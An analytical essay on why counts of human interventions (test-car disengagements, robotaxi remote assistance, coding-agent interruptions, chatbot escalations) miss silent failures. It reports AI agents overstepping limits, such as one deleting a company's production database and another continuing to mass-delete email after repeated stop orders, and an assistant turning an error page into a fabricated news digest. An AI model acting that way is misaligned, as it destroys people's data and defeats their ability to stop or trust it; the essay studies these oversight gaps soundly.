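# Counting Failures by Human Intervention, and the Failures in AI Agents That Nobody Notices

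## What does a count of human interventions measure?

An intervention rate measures how often people have to step in while an autonomous system works. Companies that test self-driving cars have reported how often the cars' autonomous mode disengaged, alongside the miles driven. Makers of coding agents (programs that use a language model to write and run software for a user) count how often the user interrupts. Businesses with a support chatbot track the share of customers who end up talking to an employee. A falling rate often reflects progress, but the count includes a failure only if somebody or something noticed it and acted. A low rate can therefore come from a system that rarely fails or from one whose failures nobody notices.

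### Terms

An *intervention* occurs whenever a person takes over, stops or corrects an autonomous system's task, or the system hands the task to a person. A test driver who grabs the wheel intervenes, and so does a programmer who halts a coding agent because it is editing the wrong file.

A *disengagement* occurs when the test driver or the vehicle itself switches off autonomous mode during testing. For example, a driver causes one by braking because the car has not slowed for a cyclist. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* was the best-known rule for collecting such counts until the state moved to replace it. It covered both detected failures of the technology and takeovers required for safe operation. Software agents have no official equivalent. The closest parallel is in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and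 colleagues, 2026), where 20 people worked through web tasks with a browsing agent, and some stepped in late, kept control and finished the job themselves.

An *escalation* is an agent's decision to pass a task or question to a human. A support chatbot escalates when it transfers a refund dispute to an employee. A driverless car escalates when it contacts a remote assistant. The *Order to Adopt*, the new testing rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes a remote assistant as a person who advises the car in a situation it cannot manage but does not drive it.

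A *silent failure* is a failure that triggers no intervention, escalation or alarm when it happens. On the road, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the example of a dangerous situation that neither the car nor the driver recognises and that ends well by luck. For software, Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that ran scheduled jobs and sent its owner news digests. A logging bug saved an error page where the day's material should have been. The language model read the error text and wrote a fluent analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the owner received it as a routine digest while every automated check stayed green. (Reliability engineers also use "silent" for a machine that stops producing output. Here the output keeps coming.)

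### What sets off an intervention

A human supervisor, the system itself, or the user can start an intervention, and each does so under different conditions.

To intervene, a supervisor must be paying attention, see what the system is doing, recognise it as wrong, and have enough time and a working control. Public incident records contain breakdowns at all of these points. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents by what went wrong between an AI agent and the people around it. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but left no real chance to stop it, as when a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in roughly nine seconds. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or reach a human did not restore control. For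 example, a director at Meta repeatedly told an agent to stop mass-deleting her email, but she lost more than 200 messages before she got to her computer and killed the process. One incident could fall under several categories, and the collection includes only incidents that became public, so the numbers do not show how common each breakdown is in ordinary use.

In the PocketOS case, the agent finished the damage in nine seconds, which left nothing to interrupt. The intervention count for a session like that can be zero even when the loss is obvious afterwards.

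Attention is the condition most likely to weaken. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking but stop looking closely at what they approve. Better design is part of the remedy. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that an interface has to let people observe as well as act, and should show them the steps they can take, a standard that a stop button alone would not meet.

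The system can also trigger the intervention, by shutting itself off or asking for help. Zhao and colleagues call it passive disengagement when a subsystem in the car detects a failure or a danger and ends autonomous driving. This requires some internal sign of trouble, a threshold for acting on it, and a way to hand the task to an alert driver or a remote assistant, or to reach a stable stop, which the California DMV calls a minimal risk condition. A system that is confidently wrong produces no such sign. In Wu's assistant there was a sign, but the language model received it as material to summarise. A request for help also does not always indicate a fault. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the most common reason Claude Code stopped itself, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

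Lastly, the user can ask for a human, for example by typing "agent" into a chat window or pressing a button to end a ride. The user must first know that something is wrong, know that a human is available, and think the matter worth the trouble. Someone who has just received a wrong but plausible answer about a refund deadline may know that a human is available, but has no reason to ask for one. Some companies nonetheless treat the absence of a request as a good sign. Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, records an "assumed resolution" when the customer neither asked for the support team nor replied negatively. In a post on Intercom's forum, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a customer objected that leaving the chat is not a safe sign of a solved problem, and asked for a report on people who come back with a new conversation.

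The person harmed may not be a user. Wang and colleagues include a case in which an agent, while testing what it could do with a booking system, removed another member from a waitlist. That member had no connection to the agent and no way to call anyone.

### Caught, needless and silent

Every case a system handles falls into one of the table's four cells, depending on whether the system failed and whether anybody intervened. Failures include cases where the system would have failed if left alone, because a good intervention comes before the damage. For simplicity, we also assume that people act on every alarm.

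| | Intervention | No intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **System failed, or would have** | Caught failure | Silent failure |
| **System sound** | Needless intervention | Quiet success |

An intervention rate is the sum of the two cells in the left-hand column, caught failures and needless interventions, divided by the amount of use. It doesn't include silent failures. Silent failures and quiet successes are both *unflagged cases*, which end with no intervention, escalation or alarm, and nothing in the log distinguishes them.

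Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 tasks. Agent A fails on 60. Its users catch 50 of those failures, miss 10, and step in needlessly on 20 other tasks. Agent B fails on 200. Its users catch 60 of those failures, miss 140, and step in needlessly on 10 other tasks. Both agents have 70 interventions, a rate of 7%, but Agent A's failure rate is 6% and Agent B's is 20%. The gap between the intervention rate and the failure rate depends on the *catch rate*, the share of real failures that lead to an intervention, and on how often people step in when nothing is wrong.

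Needless interventions do occur in real systems. Zhao and colleagues mention test drivers who take over because they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is uncomfortable. Stakeholders pressed the California DMV to replace disengagement reports partly because routine deactivations unrelated to safety were inflating them. The reasons for interrupting coding agents are even more mixed. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 19% of them, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which may or may not count as a failure. The largest group, 32%, combined missing technical context with corrections, so an unknown share of it reflects incomplete requests more than mistakes by the agent.

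A more basic problem is telling a caught failure from a needless intervention. A log shows that the driver took over, but not what the car would have done in the next two seconds without the takeover. Guo and colleagues found that some users stopped the agent as a precaution, particularly before steps they could not undo, and nobody knows which row of the table those cases belong in.

Finding silent failures takes a separate search. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of coding agents and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests but had security weaknesses. The tasks came from two security-focused datasets, so the share (about one run in six) is weak evidence about everyday programming, but it shows that many failures can go unnoticed when tests are the only check. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure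 that serves language models, argues more generally that crashes and timeouts get fixed because monitoring detects them, while wrong results that pass every health check are left out of reliability figures however common they are. The catalogue has only two silent entries, so it can suggest how these failures are missed but can't measure how often.

### Per mile, per turn, per contact

The choice of denominator can change an intervention rate more than a difference between systems does. Suppose a user interrupts a coding agent three times in an hour. If each of the agent's turns lasts two minutes, the user interrupts 10% of 30 turns. If each turn lasts ten minutes, the user interrupts 50% of six turns, although the hourly rate is still three.

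Published figures therefore need to include their units. Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The rise with experience doesn't contradict the fall over time, because the two sets of figures cover different people and use different units.

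Miles have a similar problem, since a car has far fewer chances to fail on a mile of empty freeway than on a mile of city street. The California Code of Regulations required companies to report the type of road for disengagements, but only the total autonomous miles per month for each vehicle. Without mileage by road type, nobody can calculate a disengagement rate for city streets alone.

Counting by action requires a definition of one intervention. Guo and colleagues use two measures. *Intervention frequency* is the number of times the human took control divided by all the steps in the task, and *intervention intensity* is the human's steps divided by the agent's. If a user takes over once in a 20-step task and performs eight of the steps, the frequency is 1/20, or 5%, and the intensity is 8/12, or 67%. Counting by customer contact is coarser than either measure. AWS's *AI agent metrics*,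 the documentation for Amazon's call-centre software, defines the handoff rate as the percentage of contacts handled by AI agents that escalated to human agents or additional support. An escalated contact in which the agent answered four of five questions well counts the same as one in which it made no progress.

A count of interventions also depends on who is supervising. Guo and colleagues gave all their participants the same ten standard tasks, plus ten of their own choosing, and still found four styles of supervision, ranging from users who rarely intervened to users who traded control back and forth throughout. The same agent would have a very different intervention rate with each group.

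### Labour and failure

Despite these defects, people have good reasons to keep counting interventions. The counts take little extra work to collect, because the product already logs the events. They come from real roads and real customers, so they include situations that no test designer thought of. They also don't require a labelled test set, which is a collection of cases with known right answers. For self-driving cars, disengagements are much more frequent than serious accidents and so provide more data, and many are near misses whose causes engineers can study and fix before anyone gets hurt. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted forecasting models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and they consider such forecasts valuable for planning further road tests.

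A count of human interventions measures labour well. If a support bot takes 10,000 contacts a day and hands over 20% of them, and each handoff takes an employee six minutes, the company needs 200 hours of staff time a day. For this purpose, an intervention rate correctly counts needless handoffs along with necessary ones, because both take up staff time. It also correctly leaves out silent failures, which take no staff time unless the customer calls back.

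Even here, the count covers only the work of stepping in. Anthropic notes that new users of Claude Code tend to approve actions one at a time and so have less need to interrupt. Their lower interruption rate therefore comes with more supervision. A full account of labour would include the approvals and the time spent watching.

A count of human interventions is an inaccurate measure of failure because it includes needless interventions and omits silent failures. Zhao and colleagues favour disengagement data for planning, but call its use as an indicator of safety wrong and potentially dangerous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, makes a related distinction between autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement, and capability, how well it performs on evaluations. A low intervention rate is evidence of autonomy, but a highly autonomous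 agent can still do the job badly.

Some organisations already measure success separately from human intervention. AWS lists a goal success rate apart from the handoff rate, and bases it on a language model's assessment of the whole conversation, including whether the result is free of errors. That assessment can be mistaken, but it covers contacts where nobody asked for help. Anthropic likewise reported that interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session and that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months. A language model, Claude, did this grading too. Still, the claim that the agent improved rests on the success rate, because the fall in interventions alone would fit equally well with staff having stopped checking.

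## What did California's disengagement reports show, and why were they dropped?

For more than a decade, California collected disengagement reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads. Journalists and the companies used them to judge who was ahead. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026.

### What companies had to report

The old rule in the California Code of Regulations counted a disengagement only if a failure of the technology was detected or safe operation required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For a car without a driver, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology.

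Every company with a testing permit filed a report once a year, covering December to November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. It also listed each car's autonomous miles by month. The rule didn't require a ratio, but anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements, and "miles per disengagement" became the figure people compared.

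### The league table

Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 2,578 disengagements at nine companies in 2016. Waymo had 124 in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. Bosch, the car-parts maker, had more than 1,400 in 983 miles.

*What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) put Waymo at 5,596 miles per disengagement in 2017 and General Motors' Cruise at 1,254. By 2019 Cruise had nearly caught up, with 12,221 miles to Waymo's 13,219, according to Claims Journal. The startup Zoox averaged about 1,700 miles that year, and Apple averaged 118, up from one mile the year before. Aurora was moving away from road testing toward simulation. Only 13,429 of its 39,729 test miles in 2019 were fully autonomous, and it ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day.

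Some entries covered too few miles to mean much. In 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile autonomous drive with no disengagements, which makes its miles per disengagement infinite. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate close to one disengagement every four miles.

The California DMV published the last annual figures on 20 February 2026, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025. The DMV repeated its long-standing warning that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

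### Four objections

The strongest objection to the league table is that companies did not count the same events. Harris reported that Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year. The company then simulated what the car would have done without each takeover, and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. If there were 5,000 takeovers in 2016, counting all of them would have lowered Waymo's figure from 5,128 miles per disengagement to 127. The filter had some basis in the rule, which covered only takeovers that safety required. But the rule set no method for identifying them, so each company used its own.

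This objection is much weaker against one company's trend, provided the company keeps the same filter. In Waymo's simulations, 13 takeovers in 2015 and nine in 2016 prevented contact with an obstacle or another road user, while mileage rose by half. The rate per mile therefore fell by more than 50%, which is useful information about Waymo to the extent that one trusts the simulator.

A second objection is that companies tested on different kinds of roads. Cruise drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles in 2017 within San Francisco, while other companies also tested in suburbs and on freeways. A car might disengage once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 miles on the freeway. With 80% of its test miles in the city and the rest on the freeway, it would average 1,235 miles per disengagement. With only 20% in the city, the same car running the same software would average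 4,167. The reports did not break down mileage by road type, so outsiders could not correct for this.

Companies also tested for different purposes. A Bosch spokesperson told Bigelow that the company used its three California cars to try out unusual situations for systems that would not launch soon. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had two of the worst disengagement rates in the 2017 reports, but at about the same time the consultancy Navigant Research ranked the partnership between Bosch and Daimler, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, third in the industry.

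The third objection is that the software kept changing. An annual average combines many versions and may not accurately describe any of them. Cruise went from one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months of the 2017 reporting year to one every 5,224 in the last three, so its published average of 1,254 was out of date when it appeared. Zhao and colleagues add that an improving trend does not mean every update is an improvement. A forecast based on the trend cannot reflect a bad update until the next failure occurs.

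How much this matters depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose Waymo had released a version in 2019 that was twice as likely to disengage as the old one. If disengagements occur independently, there is about a 41% chance that test cars would have driven 13,219 miles on the new version with no more than one disengagement. At its 2016 pace, Waymo would have covered that distance in about eight days, so it would have found out fairly soon, but a company that drove a few thousand test miles a year might never have known.

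Finally, the reports covered only testing on California's public roads. They left out other states, private tracks, simulation, and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. This gap grew as the technology matured. By September 2025 Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. A bill in the 2023–24 session of the California Legislature would have extended disengagement reports to deployed cars, but deployed cars were still exempt in February 2026. Within the test programme, nearly half of the final year's test miles had no driver in the seat to disengage the system.

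### More crashes than disengagements

From September to November 2017, Cruise had only 12 disengagements in 62,689 miles, its best quarter of the year by the usual measure of miles per disengagement. Yet in both September and October it reported more crashes than disengagements. Over the whole reporting year, Bigelow found, Cruise drove 26% of California's autonomous miles and was involved in 21 of the 27 reported crashes. It had one crash every 6,270 miles, while Waymo had one every 88,136. Waymo drove about fourteen times as far per crash as Cruise, but only about four and a half times as far per disengagement.

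These numbers don't prove that Cruise's cars were at fault. If another driver rear-ends a self-driving car waiting at a light, the test driver has nothing to correct. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. Cruise attributed its record at least in part to San Francisco's traffic. But a self-driving car can contribute to a rear-end crash by braking too hard unnecessarily. The test driver may not have time to override a sudden stop, or may see no need to once the car has stopped. Federal regulators later investigated Cruise over this kind of braking, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

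Zhao and colleagues give a more general reason why the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. The count depends on the driver's ability to supervise, which changes as the car improves. Drivers who rarely see a mistake are likely to watch less closely and trust the car more, so they become worse at spotting danger and less ready to believe they need to act. The share of failures they catch can therefore fall along with the failure rate.

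For example, suppose an early version of a car has 100 dangerous failures per million miles, and its drivers catch 95 of them. A later version has 40, and its drivers, who are now less alert, catch 32. Disengagements have fallen by about two-thirds, but uncaught failures have risen from five to eight. These numbers are invented, and Zhao and colleagues do not measure how fast supervision declines. They show that the disengagement rate can fall while safety worsens, so a falling rate does not prove that the cars are safer.

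They do see a possible role for the data in a safety argument, if someone first cleans the logs by removing the spurious disengagements and adding the hazardous situations that went undetected. A company can identify the spurious disengagements by reviewing its records of takeovers. It would need better monitoring to find the undetected situations, because nobody flagged them at the time.

### The case for the reports

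The reports were the only regular public data on self-driving car testing. In covering the 2019 figures, Claims Journal still called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Arizona, Nevada and Michigan also hosted testing but did not require similar reports, and federal regulators asked only for voluntary safety assessments. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, told Bigelow that without the state's rules the public could not find out what companies were doing on public roads.

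Simpson also used the figures to argue that the cars were not ready. In 2017 the industry averaged one disengagement every 220 miles. The conclusion was sound at the time, but the average was poor evidence for it because Bosch and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 62% of the disengagements and only 0.5% of the miles. Without them, the figure would have been one every 584 miles.

Some of the criticism was self-interested. By the time the 2019 figures came out, Waymo was publicly dismissing the metric, and Cruise's founder Kyle Vogt had called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". He also called it a myth that disengagements indicate readiness for commercial deployment. Two years earlier, a Cruise spokesperson had cited the company's November 2017 disengagement rate to explain its confidence that it could launch in 2019. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in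 autonomy, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, since the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Urmson, by contrast, worried that measuring by the rate would put pressure on test drivers.

McPherson's point suggests that fuller written descriptions would have made the reports more useful. The descriptions revealed more about a car's weaknesses than the ratio did, and more detail would have helped outsiders tell a software fault from a cautious driver. Vogt proposed reviewing large volumes of raw video, which would have been a better source than the count but would have left the public dependent on whatever the companies chose to release.

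### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV took twenty months to replace the disengagement reports, from a first draft in August 2024 to final approval on 28 April 2026, which it announced that day in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The formal proposal of April 2025 still included the reports. The department announced their removal, among other changes, that December in *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*.

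The California DMV explained the decision in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It accepted the companies' complaint about routine deactivations, which they said were especially common with a test driver aboard. It concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the new measures would reflect actual performance problems more accurately.

This reasoning rests partly on a loose description of the old rule. The department writes that companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule covered only deactivations prompted by a detected failure or a safety need. If routine deactivations filled the reports, that was partly because companies and the state had never agreed on what the definition of a disengagement meant. A clearer definition might have fixed that without a new metric.

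For testing with a driver, monthly reports of each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" replace the disengagement reports. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the traffic, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. A *performance relevant system failure* is a malfunction, in the self-driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that task on a sustained basis. Degraded performance also counts. A takeover would not qualify if the driver merely disliked the look of a junction, though a camera failure in traffic presumably would.

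Other cases are harder to classify. The definition doesn't make clear whether it counts as a malfunction when a car misjudges a gap in traffic even though every sensor works and the software runs as its engineers intended. Two companies could reasonably disagree, so the old dispute over which takeovers were necessary for safety may become one over which takeovers followed a malfunction.

A more serious limit is that the California DMV's adopted text still requires a report only when a test driver took over the driving, or brought the car to a safe stop, in response to a system failure. The new rule is designed to filter out needless interventions, but it misses failures that the driver doesn't notice. When a faulty sensor makes a car drift towards a parked lorry, the company must report the failure if the driver grabs the wheel, but this report will not include it if the driver is looking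 elsewhere and the car passes with a few centimetres to spare.

The rules correct one weakness by requiring companies to report these failures whatever a simulation predicts about the likely outcome, so Waymo can no longer use its old filter to exclude them. Companies must also give the time and coordinates of each failure, which will let outsiders see what kind of road it happened on. However, the mileage reports still don't separate miles by type of road, so outsiders can't use them to calculate a failure rate for city streets.

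### Records that do not need a test driver

Four other kinds of data can reveal a problem even when no test driver reacts to it. Each is triggered by a different event and misses different problems.

| Record | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Cars that make a mistake and keep moving |
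| Hard braking | The car slows sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Cars that should have braked and did not |
| Collision | A crash meets the federal reporting criteria | Near misses |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation | Violations with no officer present |

The new reports on immobilisations fill the most obvious gap. The DMV had previously learned of these stops only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now report how long each immobilised car was stopped, how it was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.

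Many of the stops in the blackout might not qualify, though, because the definition requires that someone retrieve the car or that a human drive it, at the scene or remotely. Waymo's cars completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then continues by itself would seem to fall outside the definition, even though the drivers behind it would call that a failure.

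A hard-braking report is required when a test car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. These are physical measurements, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the manoeuvre. The report must also include the kind of object the system perceived, with "no recognized object" as one of the options. This should help distinguish cars that brake for nothing from cars that brake hard for good reason, such as a child running into the road. The California DMV excluded slower roads partly to avoid reports of harmless manoeuvres, but this also excludes many of the streets where people walk and cycle. Deployed cars are exempt from this report.

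California now requires companies to report collisions during both testing and deployment, using the federal format. That requirement would remain even if the federal government dropped its own. Crashes are much more directly connected to harm than disengagements are, but they are rarer, and many involve another driver's mistake.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see an autonomous car apparently break a traffic law. The officers are independent of the company, whereas the earlier measures, apart from some crash reports, had no independent observer. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 if the officer asks for priority review. The rules set no specific penalty, and the California State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with the notices. The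 number of notices will depend partly on how many officers are on the road and how willing they are to fill in the form.

Later events show why outside observation matters. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that California regulators barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents. In one, a robotaxi tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Even the old rule would not have required a disengagement report for a robotaxi in commercial service.

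### When nobody is in the driver's seat

In a robotaxi, the closest equivalent to a takeover is a request for remote assistance, for example when the car meets a confusing lane closure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides in total.

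That is one agent for every 43 cars, and at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride. These staffing figures are consistent with a very wide range of request rates, so they don't show that the cars rarely need help. At 30 seconds per request, the cars would send a request about once every three miles if the agents were busy all the time, and about once every 280 miles if they were busy 1% of the time.

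The companies know how often their remote staff step in, but they do not publish the figure. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) for it, and all seven refused, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published that March. California's new monthly reports don't require it either. An immobilisation report must mention any attempt at remote assistance, but if the advice works and the car drives on, there is normally nothing to report. The public therefore knows less about how often people help a commercial robotaxi than it knew in 2016 about how often people intervened in test cars.

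Even a published count would have to be read carefully, because "intervention" means different things at different companies. Tesla's remote staff can drive the car at up to 10 mph, while Waymo says its agents give advice that the car can reject. Waymo also says its agents don't monitor the cars continuously and respond only to requests from them. If a car makes an error it doesn't detect, it sends no request, and there is no test driver to notice. Remote assistance counts would therefore be even worse than disengagements at revealing silent failures.

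Sometimes the human's help is wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In a simple count, that would be one intervention, the same as a request that prevented a crash.

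## What do interruption and escalation rates say about software agents?

Makers of software agents freely publish figures comparable to the remote-assistance rates that robotaxi companies keep private, usually as evidence that the agents are improving. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is the most useful starting point because it explains its counting method. The figures for customer-service agents come mostly from vendors, and working out what they mean requires reading help pages and price lists.

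### Experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic could study whole sessions because Claude Code is its own product. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the transcripts, so Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic links the two increases to experienced users stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each action.

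The change of setting alone could raise the interruption rate. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and neither figure changes with experience. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, and sessions are equally long, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9% even if the agent hasn't become worse and users haven't become more watchful. But the gap between 1% and 21% is very wide, so there were probably other causes as well.

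Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in mid-February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who rely on the tool that heavily may also have supervised it differently from the average newcomer from the start.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. The data partly support this, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. But they don't show what share of the agent's mistakes those users notice. The study also covers only one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, where people can test the result. Anthropic thinks supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise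 as doing it.

Data on agents that other companies build on Anthropic's public API are less reassuring. Claude classified 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement when they had none. If complex tasks also go wrong more often, people are supervising less where there are more failures to catch.

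### Two ways to get from 5.4 to 3.3

The table gives two hypothetical explanations for why interventions per session fell among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025. The first is that the agent made half as many mistakes, and the second is that it made just as many but users caught half as large a share of them.

| | Failures per session | Catch rate | Caught failures | Needless interventions | All interventions | Silent failures |
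|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 6 | 70% | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| December, better agent | 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| December, less checking | 6 | 35% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Both December rows have the same intervention count, but the second has more than four times as many silent failures. Both changes could also have happened together. Anthropic says its users gave Claude more autonomy over this period.

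The success rate doubled on the hardest of four categories of task, which supports the explanation that the agent improved. But the intervention figure is an average over sessions, so the two aren't directly comparable. Anthropic doesn't give the starting success rate, so it could have risen from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. If Claude, as the grader, took a user's silence as a sign that the work was fine, less checking by users would also have raised the success rate. Having people run the code and grade a sample would settle much of this.

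### Most objections are not interruptions

Independent data suggest that interruptions make up a small share of users' objections. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. After about another 46%, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected the work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions would have captured about one objection in eleven.

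The sample consists of early adopters working in public, and a language model did most of the labelling, so the 46% is not a good estimate for programmers in general. But the gap between the two numbers is too large for moderate labelling errors to close.

Developers can also reject work without objecting, for example by deleting 200 lines at the end of a session, which is not an interruption. Only 59% of the code that agents produced in these sessions ended up in users' commits, the changes saved to the project's history. The agents rewrote some of the rest, and users discarded much of it.

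Interruptions are often unrelated to failure. The reasons Anthropic published cover only 68% of them, and the largest category includes both the user's omissions and the agent's mistakes.

Later work separates these more carefully. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, instructs a language model to label a message as pushback if the person corrects, interrupts or redirects the agent because of what it did. Supplying information the agent could not have had does not count. So "use the staging server" is pushback if the agent ignored an earlier instruction to use it, but not if nobody had mentioned the server. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that also uses simulated users, gives explicit corrections full weight and hints of doubt less. It reports the result alongside task correctness, which seems the right way to present it.

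Even a good count of users' objections can miss a serious problem. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted and pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code as in sessions where the human wrote some or all of it. But a security scanner flagged 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents, about three times the 0.15 in code that humans and agents wrote together. Scanners raise false alarms, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

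The two studies' results on escalation also differ. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They call the difference surprising. The users, dates and labelling methods differed, so neither study gives a reliable estimate of how often Claude Code asks for help in general.

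### Nine times longer

Companies also report how long an agent works before it stops. In the February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the very longest turns grew longer. The duration that only one in a thousand turns exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The rise was smooth. Anthropic would have expected jumps at each new model release if better models were the only cause, and it suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product also contributed. Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates output. Anthropic offers a mode that is 2.5 times faster, which could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without changing how much the agent does unsupervised.

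*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an August post on Anthropic's product blog, reported that Claude "works 9x longer between interruptions" in auto mode than under the previous default, which asked the user to approve each action. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead and blocks actions that look harmful. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

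Vorwerck attributes the ninefold increase to sessions pausing less often, as one would expect after most of the pauses were removed. Suppose an agent works for 90 minutes and stops 45 times, 40 times for permission and five times because the user objects. It stops every two minutes on average. Without the permission requests, it would stop every 18 minutes, nine times less often, while making the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the requests, so few of the missing stops would have been corrections.

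The figure also presumably relies on people who had chosen auto mode, since Vorwerck's post is dated 7 August, a week before Anthropic began switching new sessions to auto mode by default. Those people may have chosen it because they had long tasks to run.

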